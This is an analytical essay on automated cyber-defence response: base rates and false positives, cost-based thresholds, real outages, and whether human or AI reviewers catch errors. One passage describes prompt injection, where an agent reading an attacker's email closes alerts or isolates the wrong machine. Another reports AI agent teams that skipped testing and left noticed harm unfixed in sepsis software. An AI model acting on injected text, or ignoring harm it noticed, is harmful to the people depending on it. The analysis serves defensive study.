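In September 2026 Dave Chismon of the NCSC set out why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all "political". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the argument. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when a break-in works or planted malware contacts its operator, which suits automated tools. Defensive work often has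 no clear success state. A failed attack may have no further consequences, but a patch that takes down the company's remote-access system causes the disruption the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Flake and Chismon use "political" to mean the politics of an organisation. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists typical obstacles: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when systems can be down for patching, and winning approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. An AI that can write a patch still cannot agree the downtime needed to install it. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026. Their customers have to find time to install them, so this limit may already matter a good deal.

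The conclusion that a person must weigh each action goes further than current practice, though. Defender contains machines on live networks every day without anyone weighing each case first. The NCSC's own criteria, which rate the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, help explain why this can be acceptable. Isolating one ordinary laptop for a limited time is low risk on most of these criteria, while changing a firewall rule for the whole company has a wide reach and effects that are hard to predict. The argument seems right for an open-ended agent with broad permissions, but too strong for a narrow action that someone can easily undo.

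The NCSC nevertheless recommends starting with AI that does less than Defender. Its example of a low-risk use is AI that summarises threat intelligence for analysts. According to Heaton, the agency's wider test is that a tool should advise a person without changing systems itself, cover a limited set of systems, and be easy to reverse if it is wrong.

Attack and defence also differ less sharply than the maxim suggests. Finding and repairing flaws is defensive work, yet the AI Cyber Challenge could score it, even if the automatic checks let some bad patches through. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Chismon's objection applies mainly to the third. The agency regards the safety problem of automated response as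 unsolved and plans to publish a research agenda on it. Even so, it is building Cyber Shield, a programme meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

The argument also barely accounts for the harm that waiting can do. It compares a botched defensive action with a failed attack, and the defender obviously has more to lose from the botched action. But an analyst looking at the clerk's laptop at two in the morning has to compare a botched action with an attack that may succeed during the wait. Wrongly isolating one laptop is a small risk if the intruder is about to encrypt the company's files, but waiting for a person may be much safer if the alarm is probably false and the machine runs a hospital's records.

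## How often is an automatic response wrong, and what does a mistake cost?

An analyst deciding whether to isolate the clerk's laptop or wait needs to know how likely the alarm is to be false. The detector's accuracy is not enough to work this out, because when attacks are rare, nearly every alarm can be false even if the detector classifies nearly every event correctly.

### Why most alarms are false

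Suppose a network produces a million events a day and ten of them are hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If the software isolated a machine after every alarm, 99% of the isolations would be mistakes.

People who expect such a detector to be right 99% of the time are committing the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare attacks are to begin with. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. One can write the calculation as odds:

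odds that an alarm is real = (hostile events ÷ harmless events) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

In the example, the first term is about 1 to 100,000 and the second is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so the odds that an alarm is true are about 1 to 101. Catching every attack would hardly change the odds. For 99% of alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

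Detectors that look for unusual behaviour, rather than known attacks, have fallen far short of that. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors wrongly flagged around one harmless event in a hundred, and that a rare exception flagged one in a thousand. Detectors may have improved since then, but even the exception would have needed a false-alarm rate 10,000 times lower.

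Laboratory tests can hide the problem. If half the events in a test are attacks, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms are true. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that such precision figures are misleading when attacks are more common in the test data than on a real network. It recommends discussing false positives relative to the number of harmless events, which shows how much work they would create.

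Defender combines several signs of an attack, which is one way to reach the 99% precision that Microsoft requires for automatic containment. If a second sign is as informative as the first and independent of it, the odds in the example improve by another factor of 990, to nearly 10 to 1. A third such sign would raise them to almost 10,000 to 1.

However, the signs are often not independent. A harmless overnight software update could make the clerk's laptop run an unfamiliar tool, contact several servers and do both at a strange hour. Requiring several signs also means missing more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless events. If any one can raise the alarm, together they catch 95% of attacks but wrongly flag 14% of harmless events. If all three had to agree, the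 same figures imply that they would wrongly flag one harmless event in 8,000 but catch only 24% of attacks. The inputs are illustrative, but any real system faces the same trade-off.

Even if Defender's precision really were 99%, about 350 of the roughly 35,000 incidents it reportedly disrupts each month would be false alarms. Precision would also vary between customers. For a company with the same amount of harmless traffic as the average customer but a tenth as many attacks, it would be about 91%.

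### Where to set the threshold

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. Most detectors give each event a score for how suspicious it looks, and someone has to choose the score at which the software acts. Aljumaily and colleagues use a standard result from signal detection theory for the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

τ* = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln η, where η = (c_FP × π₀)/(c_FN × π₁)

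- τ* is the best threshold, and the software acts on any score above it.
- μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores of harmless and hostile events.
- σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, which the formula assumes is the same for both kinds of event.
- π₀ and π₁ are the shares of events that are harmless and hostile.
- c_FP is the cost of a false positive, such as a wrong isolation, and c_FN is the cost of a missed attack.
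- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first part of the formula is the midpoint between the two averages. The second part raises the threshold when harmless events are more common or wrong isolations do more harm, and lowers it when missed attacks do more harm.

Suppose harmless events score 0 on average, hostile ones score 5.4 and the spread is 1. This is roughly the detector from the first example, whose threshold is about 3.1. With ten attacks in a million events, the best threshold depends on costs as follows.

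| Cost of a missed attack | Best threshold | Wrong isolations per million events | Attacks caught out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times a wrong isolation | 3.55 | 190 | 9.7 |
| 10 times a wrong isolation | 4.41 | 5 | 8.4 |
| The same as a wrong isolation | 4.83 | Fewer than 1 | 7.1 |

In the first row, about 95% of isolations are mistakes, but any other threshold would do more harm on average. This could be reasonable for ordinary laptops that an analyst can reconnect in a minute. If a wrong isolation does a hundred times more harm, perhaps because the machine is a hospital's records server, the best threshold rises to the value in the second row and the software misses more attacks. To reach 99% precision, this detector would need a threshold of about 5.3, at which it would miss nearly half of all attacks.

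No single precision standard can therefore suit every machine, or even the same machine on every day.

In practice, nobody knows the costs or the share of hostile events precisely. But the formula uses a logarithm, so in this example a tenfold error in either one moves the threshold by only 0.43. The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is probably more dangerous. Real networks produce more very strange but harmless events than a bell curve predicts, and the false-positive rate at a high threshold depends on those events.

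The formula also treats every mistake as equally harmful, however many happen at once. At one company with 1,000 laptops, the software might wrongly isolate one laptop a day. At another, it might make no mistakes for 999 days and then wrongly isolate all 1,000 in one morning. The error rates are almost the same, but the first company's help desk can cope, while the second company has to stop work.

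### Mistakes that reached many organisations at once

The best-documented failures resemble the second company's, partly because nobody outside an organisation hears about one wrongly isolated laptop. These cases help show how large mistakes happen, but they cannot provide an error rate.

In April 2025 Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, blocked accounts at many organisations after false warnings that their passwords had leaked. Microsoft's explanation to customers appears in *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), whose writer lost access to Teams. Microsoft had found that it was wrongly recording some users' refresh tokens, which let people stay signed in without re-entering a password. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated the warnings. Many administrators instead blamed a new feature that, according to *Microsoft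 Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025), was designed to detect leaked credentials and lock the accounts.

Each blocked user could recover by resetting the password if somebody worked out what had happened, but Microsoft's status page showed no problem. The company said the alerts went out over five hours on Sunday 20 April, but the blocked administrator's log shows the action at 05:01 UTC on Saturday. Microsoft did not say in its statement how many accounts were blocked. One administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* had about half a dozen blocked accounts, none with any other sign of risk.

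According to Microsoft, the Entra warnings were a side effect of a clean-up, not the result of a detector misjudging anyone's behaviour, so no test of the detector's false-positive rate would have predicted them.

A year later, after an update on 30 April 2026, Defender flagged some genuine root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware and removed them from some machines. Windows uses root certificates to work out which websites and programs it can trust. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) explains that Microsoft had added the detection rule quickly after a real security incident at DigiCert, and that the rule was too broad.

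Microsoft had released a fix by 4 May. Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, says the update should restore the missing certificates automatically. But Underhill reports that some organisations had already mistaken the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. SC Media also describes users reinstalling Windows, and restoring the certificates could not recover the time spent on this work. The number of affected machines is not public.

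In a smaller case, on 2 September 2026, Defender treated ordinary Google Search links as malicious, and TechSpot reports that Microsoft took about seven and a half hours to fix the problem. Each blocked link was a nuisance, but the nuisances added up because the error affected Office 365 customers in many places on the same working day.

Microsoft says that customers can undo most kinds of remediation action themselves after a false positive. The exceptions include anything done through Live Response, which analysts use to work on a machine remotely, so people take some of the least reversible actions by hand.

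### Outages that were not mistaken containments

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, probably the most famous failure of security software, was caused by a faulty update, not a false alarm. The update was a routine automatic one, meant to help CrowdStrike's program recognise new threats. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the update supplied 21 input fields, but the program was set up to receive 20. The program then read memory outside its allotted area, and Windows crashed.

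Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many were working again within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July, ten days after the outage, for about 99% of its Windows sensors to come back online.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) make the same distinction in *SecODD*. They cite the CrowdStrike outage as evidence that security tools can disrupt the services they protect, and illustrate mistaken containment with an invented case in which software mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware. The two problems need different remedies. Trying the update on a few machines first might have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, but a better detector would not have.

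Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was also mostly a crash, though it produced false positives too. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring software relies on a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes and sends to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions duplicated entries in that file and doubled its size. The software failed when the file exceeded the 200-entry limit.

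Visitors to many sites saw an error page. An older version of the system did not crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away real people. The automatic safeguard was wrong about all of these visitors at once, even though no attacker was involved.

The engineers at first suspected an attack. Good and bad versions of the file alternated every few minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down. The failures began at about 11:20 UTC, and the team did not restore the old file until 14:30. All systems were back to normal at 17:06.

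For much of the outage, most customers who wanted to change their own settings could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page depended on a service that had also failed. An override is of little use if it depends on the system it is supposed to correct. Cloudflare has since finished work on safer configuration changes and emergency procedures that it says would have prevented this outage.

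The outages of November 2026 also need careful interpretation. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI agents were not involved. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

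Only the NSA's outage has a publicly stated connection with defence. The agency said that an internal network had gone offline during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after urgent patching of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, in which AI had recently helped find serious flaws. If Clayton is right, hurried defensive patching caused the outage. Nothing in the account suggests that the decision to patch was automated, so it is weak evidence about autonomous response.

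### Errors that an opponent provokes

All of these failures were accidents. A false-positive rate is an average over ordinary events, so it is a poor guide when someone deliberately creates unusual ones. Ghanem contrasts a recommendation system, whose user ignores a mistake, with a defence system, whose opponent looks for the mistake and exploits it again.

An attacker can try to make the defence shut out its own users. If the software disables any account that seems to be under attack, an attacker can stop a clerk from working by making the clerk's account look that way, without getting into it. The detector may be correct, since somebody is attacking the account. The response would then be counted as a success when precision is calculated, although it did what the attacker wanted.

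A small number of deliberate false triggers can outnumber all the ordinary mistakes. At the lowest threshold in the table, the software makes about 190 wrong isolations per million events. If an opponent added 2,000 events designed to look suspicious, increasing traffic by only 0.2%, and half of them triggered an isolation, the software would make another 1,000 wrong isolations.

A slower approach is to distort the system's learned baseline of normal activity. An intruder's activity can become part of that baseline by accident, and a patient opponent could try to do this deliberately. Suppose this reduced the average score of hostile events from 5.4 to 3.4. With the threshold still at 3.55, the detector would catch about 44% of attacks instead of 97%. The false-alarm rate would stay the same, so the SOC might not notice the change. Distorting the baseline can also make legitimate work look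 suspicious.

The same error may affect more than one organisation. Ghanem points out that tools trained on the same corrupted data inherit the corruption, and that inputs that fool one model often fool others with a similar structure. A company that buys a second detector as a check may therefore get less protection than it expects if the two share training data or an underlying model.

AI agents add another weakness because they read text that attackers may have written. An agent investigating the fraudulent email sent to the clerk has to read it, and if the agent treats some of the text as an instruction, it might close the alert or ask to isolate the wrong machine. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A human analyst can also be misled by a message, but is very unlikely to mistake a line in a suspect email for an order from their employer.

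In an experiment that Ghanem cites, researchers asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code contained security flaws. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model and the task was not incident response, so these results are weak evidence of how often irrelevant text would mislead a current agent. Fixed rules on what an agent may do, like those in PocketAgents, limit the damage. But if the rules allow an agent to isolate any laptop, a misled agent can still isolate the wrong one.

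### Can an organisation trust error rates from quiet periods?

An attack can make a detector's alarms more reliable. If 1,000 of the million events were hostile instead of ten, and the attacker made no effort to deceive, about half of the first detector's alarms would be true instead of one in a hundred. An analyst who then dismissed alarms because nearly all of last month's were false would be making a serious mistake.

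Other changes raise the error rate, even without deception. Vendors write new detection rules in a hurry, as Microsoft did after the DigiCert incident. Staff install urgent patches and move systems around, so harmless activity looks less like the baseline. Engineers who expect an attack may also misread an ordinary fault as one, as Cloudflare's did when they were worried about a recent series of large attacks.

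Microsoft keeps measuring its detectors after release, so its precision figures should include responses to real attacks. But presumably most of those attackers were trying to get into a network, and few were trying to provoke the response itself. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, where they assume automatic action always works. They say that if an adversary can exploit the automatic action, the best balance moves towards more human review.

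Before relying on a published error rate, an organisation could ask whether anyone measured it while testers were trying to cause wrong responses. It could also run the same kind of test on its own systems, starting with machines whose isolation would do little harm. If the number of containments jumps, the SOC should consider that the containments may be what the attacker wants.

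## Does a human reviewer improve the decision?

Having a person approve each automatic action improves decisions only if the wrong actions this prevents matter more than the attacks it lets through. An analyst who sees the alert about the clerk's laptop may know that the IT department is testing an update, and can stop the system from isolating the laptop needlessly. But an analyst can also find an innocent explanation for a real intrusion and dismiss the alert.

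### What review gains and loses

Aljumaily and colleagues model this trade-off. Several detectors raise alerts, an analyst reviews a share of them, and the software acts on the rest without asking:

D = P_D × [p × d_H + (1 − p)]

F = P_F × [p × f_H + (1 − p)]

- D is the probability that the system acts on an attack, and F is the probability that it acts on a harmless event.
- P_D and P_F are the probabilities that the detectors flag an attack (0.984) and a harmless event (0.143).
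- p is the share of alerts that the analyst reviews.
- d_H is the probability that the analyst confirms a real attack (0.90), and f_H is the probability that the analyst wrongly confirms a false alarm (0.05).

With no review, the brackets equal 1 and the system acts on everything the detectors flag. As review rises from 12% to 100% of alerts, F falls from 0.126 to 0.007. But D also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the analyst dismisses a tenth of the real attacks.

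These probabilities are hard to compare directly because harmless events are much more common than attacks. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 1,000 events include 20 attacks and 980 harmless events.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on, out of 20 | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 19.4 | 123.5 |
| 25% | 19.2 | 106.8 |
| 100% | 17.7 | 6.9 |

Full review results in about 1.7 more missed attacks and about 117 fewer wrong actions than 12% review. Full review is worse only if a missed attack does more harm than about 68 wrong actions. That may well be true of ordinary laptops, but probably not of a hospital's records server.

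Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but their formulas don't quite show this. Wrong actions and missed attacks both change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed, so more review always avoids about 68 wrong actions for each additional attack missed. If a missed attack does less harm than those 68 wrong actions, the organisation should review every alert, and if it does more, none. A middle level could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, but the model leaves out fatigue.

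The figure of 68 also depends heavily on the detectors. In the simulation, they raise about seven false alarms for every true one, and the analyst is 9.5 times as likely to reject a false alarm as a true one. Multiplying these ratios gives about 68 wrong actions prevented for every attack wrongly dismissed. If only one alarm in a hundred were false, as Microsoft says of Defender's containment detectors, the same analyst would prevent about one wrong action for every ten attacks wrongly dismissed. Approval is therefore most useful when many alarms are false, and it can do harm when very few are.

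Aljumaily and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration and have not tested the model on data from a real SOC. They also assume that the analyst picks alerts at random. They expect better results from reviewing the highest-priority alerts first, but their own formulas seem to support the opposite. If the software acts on every alert the analyst doesn't review, the analyst helps most by checking the weakest alerts, because those are the most likely to be false.

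The model assumes that automatic containment always works. If it worked only nine times in ten, and analysts made sure that the actions they approved worked, full review would stop as many attacks as no review. On the other hand, the model assumes that review takes no time, whereas a real attacker may finish while the alert is still in the queue.

In the model, the analyst's accuracy also stays the same from the first alert to the thousandth, whatever the machine has already concluded. Research on automation gives good reasons to doubt that real analysts are this consistent.

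### Why people stop checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in factories and on flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may take over with a beginner's skill. A takeover also demands more skill than normal operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

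Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of those decisions to accept.

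Research on how people monitor automation when they are busy is especially relevant to a security operations centre (SOC), where an analyst may face thousands of alerts a day. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not cure this. They also examined automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Experts were susceptible as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

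Later research suggests that the strength of the bias depends on the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a SOC's software requires one click to approve a containment but a written explanation to reject it, that design encourages approval.

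However, many such experiments use people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when specialists did a task that matched their real work, so results from online volunteers may not apply directly to SOC analysts.

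Specialists can also be misled by wrong advice from an AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved them across a key threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and turning a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the advice was presumably good in many of the 560, so the experts must have followed the AI in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

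### How security analysts work with AI

The largest experiment with analysts looks encouraging. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two alerts either manually or with an AI product from Dropzone AI. Those with the AI finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The alliance also says they were 22% and 29% more accurate. But *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (Virtualization Review, 2025) reports much smaller gains, with accuracy of 97% with the AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. The two sets of figures may measure different things.

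Dropzone AI supported the project, although the alliance says the company had no influence on the research. A bigger limitation is that participants had to validate findings already escalated as malicious. This task tests whether the AI helps people investigate such findings, but hardly tests whether they would notice if the AI were wrong. People who accept a wrong answer can be as confident as people who have checked it, so Virtualization Review is wrong to treat the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that nobody over-relied on the AI.

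In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) watched analysts do their normal work. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for about fourteen months and built an AI assistant that could look things up but not change anything. In the last few months of that period, six other experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, each of which records one alert and its investigation. These analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%, so they were clearly not approving everything.

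But the analysts' corrections went almost entirely in one direction. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added or strengthened one. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but the figures don't show that an analyst would have caught an attack the assistant missed. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts had read the assistant's reasoning, so their decisions are not an independent measure of its accuracy.

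Many of the corrections drew on knowledge that the assistant lacked. It classified 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. This is probably the best argument for human review, because the analysts supplied a fact that no log contained. This benefit would shrink if the organisation wrote that fact down for the assistant.

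The analysts used the assistant much more once it attached screenshots of its sources to each report. An analyst can use a screenshot to confirm a claim in seconds without repeating the search, but cannot tell from it whether the assistant failed to run a search it should have run.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested how the presentation of AI advice affects people's judgement. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, and 71% with a short written explanation. Accuracy rose to 78% when they could see what would have changed the AI's advice, and to 82% with the confidence score plus an explanation they could choose to open. The sample is small, and because nobody worked without AI, the experiment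 does not show whether AI helped.

The written explanations were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends showing junior analysts written explanations first, even though this group seems the most likely to trust such explanations too readily.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among 58 people who were not security analysts. AI help improved their results at spotting fraudulent emails and network intrusions. But they accepted the AI's confident answers more readily, right or wrong, so its confident mistakes made their own errors worse. The study used GPT-4 and a weaker model. Current models would make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may be less ready for the next one.

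In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations centre staff from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks from language models. A few admitted that they did not always check the output. One manager said that once a tool seems to work, people "skip the review, because it's easier", and then skip it again. Others attributed over-reliance to workload, exhaustion and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision.

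Most interviewees wanted the models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This is understandable, since a missed attack can be very expensive. But it would send analysts more alerts, most of them false, and add to the workload and tiredness they blamed for poor checking.

One analyst also expected a generation of staff who could not work without AI. Bainbridge likewise worried that the first people to supervise automation rely on skills their successors will never acquire. The evidence from SOCs is still opinion. Tariq and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction, as some people did better alone after working with the AI. But their sessions lasted an hour at most, and skill loss would take months or years.

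If skills do fade, Aljumaily and colleagues' model shows how the decline could lead to further decline. If the analyst came to recognise 70% of real attacks instead of 90%, full review would become the worse choice once a missed attack did more harm than about 23 wrong actions, instead of 68. The organisation would then have a stronger case for automating more decisions, which would give analysts even less practice.

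### Do the person and the machine make the same mistakes?

A reviewer who misses one error in five sounds useful, but only if those errors include the ones the machine actually makes. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio to measure this:

ρ = P_esc ÷ (P_emit × P_miss)

P_emit is how often the machine makes an error, and P_miss is how often the reviewer misses planted errors. P_esc is how often the machine makes an error and the reviewer then misses it. Ghanem defines the ratio ρ for software flaws, but it works equally well for decisions about alerts. It is 1 if the machine and the reviewer fail independently, and higher if they tend to fail on the same cases.

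Suppose that a machine judges 1,000 alerts, half easy and half hard.

| | 500 easy alerts | 500 hard alerts | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Errors that get past both | 0.5 | 31.5 | 32 |

The reviewer misses 32 of the machine's 100 errors, 1.6 times the 20 we would expect from the reviewer's 20% miss rate on planted errors. Even though the reviewer has never seen the machine's answer, more errors get through because most of them are on the hard alerts, where the reviewer is also weakest.

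Reviewers can miss many more of the machine's errors if they see its verdict first. Suppose that the reviewer signs off half of the machine's verdicts without checking them and judges the rest as before. Fifty of the machine's 100 errors then get through unchecked, along with 16 of the other 50. The total of 66 is 3.3 times what one would expect from the reviewer's unaided miss rate.

However, a low ratio does not prove that a reviewer is useful. A reviewer who approves everything misses all the machine's errors and all the planted ones, which gives a ratio of 1. An organisation therefore also needs to look at the miss rate.

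Ghanem expects people and machines to share fewer blind spots than two similar machines do, because they learn in different ways, but treats this as something to measure. Ghanem also predicts that ρ will be higher when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict before judging the case. One experiment Ghanem cites supports this indirectly. It found that people relied less on AI when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer, but nobody has yet tested the prediction itself.

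### Can a second AI do the checking?

An AI reviewer does not get tired and can finish within seconds, so it could check actions that are too urgent for a person to review. But like a second detector, it may share training data with the AI it is checking, even if another company made it. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself.

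A second opinion from a different model still helps. In one study that Ghanem describes, a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, a vote among five versions brought less than half the improvement it would have if their errors had been independent. Both studies concerned writing programs, so the figures may not carry over to judging alerts.

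For some questions, a fixed check is more independent than any model. A rule that blocks the isolation of listed payroll servers still applies when the explanation for isolating one is persuasive but mistaken, though it doesn't protect servers that someone forgot to list.

Several AI agents working together may also check less than one working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but could not fully do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

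With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice harm and, when they did notice it, less likely to try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank by 84%. Each agent in a team had mostly kept to its own part of the job.

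Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help. They tried giving each agent its own reviewer, having the agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. The most effective approach was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's work.

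A SOC that divides an incident among several agents could have the same problem. One agent might read the emails, another search the logs and a third propose isolating the laptop, without any of them checking whether the clerk has to send the payroll file that morning. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered software and consulting tasks, and every model came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. On a second software task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, and the failure to check explained less of the difference.

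### When does review work?

Ghanem's conditions for effective review include four that address these problems directly, each with an indicator that an organisation can measure.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The decision can wait for longer than a competent review takes | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Competence | The analyst can do the task without AI and regularly practises doing so | Share of planted faults caught without AI help |
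| Judgement before verdict | The analyst records a view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two views differ |
| Planted test faults | The analyst regularly meets deliberate errors, so that checking has a purpose | Share caught over time; how often the analyst overrules the machine, compared with its known error rate |

The last indicator is easy to apply. If 5% of the software's decisions are wrong and an analyst has approved the last 200, the analyst has probably approved about ten wrong ones.

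Recording a judgement first takes longer, because the analyst has to examine the evidence before seeing the AI's summary, and this would remove much of the time saving that makes these tools attractive. A SOC might therefore reserve it for decisions such as isolating a server, where a mistake is serious and there is time to think. Analysts may also start entering a quick guess just to reveal the AI's answer, much as Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them. The indicators might not reveal this, since careless guesses also differ from the AI's answer.

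Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. An organisation that plants faults can reduce this risk by telling analysts that some cases are tests, revealing which ones afterwards and leaving them out of the machine's error rate. The tests should include attacks that the machine has wrongly classified as harmless, because the analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study had the least visible record of correcting these errors.

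None of the studies of analysts described here tested these conditions together or measured how often professionals approve a wrong containment. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there is little research on how the presentation of AI advice affects analysts' decisions. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would handle alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while the researchers varied the explanations and confidence scores. The experiment would be most useful if it also included cases where the AI wrongly flags harmless activity and cases where it misses a real attack.

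Ghanem also predicts, again without testing it, that when there are many alerts, people will catch more errors by carefully auditing a sample of automatic actions than by reviewing every action for approval. The prediction would be wrong if analysts who review every action kept catching the same share of errors as the number of alerts rose. A SOC could test this on low-risk actions by planting the same faults under both arrangements and counting how many its analysts find. It should also record when they find them, because an audit may not reveal that a payroll clerk's computer was wrongly isolated until after the clerk has missed the payroll deadline.

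## Can human control be set in advance instead of at the moment of action?

If an organisation can't rely on analysts to catch the software's mistakes as they happen, it can decide beforehand what the software may do, to which machines and for how long. People disagree about how far this can replace approval at the moment of action. Some want a person to approve every consequential action. Others would let the software act within fixed limits unless a person vetoes it, or leave the response entirely to the software.

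### The case for approving every consequential action

Human approval works best when few actions need it. An analyst who faces thousands of alerts will check many of them badly, but perhaps only a handful of responses a day are consequential, such as isolating a server or revoking an administrator's account. If only these need approval, the analyst has time to think about each one and may know something that no log contains, such as a data migration planned for that night.

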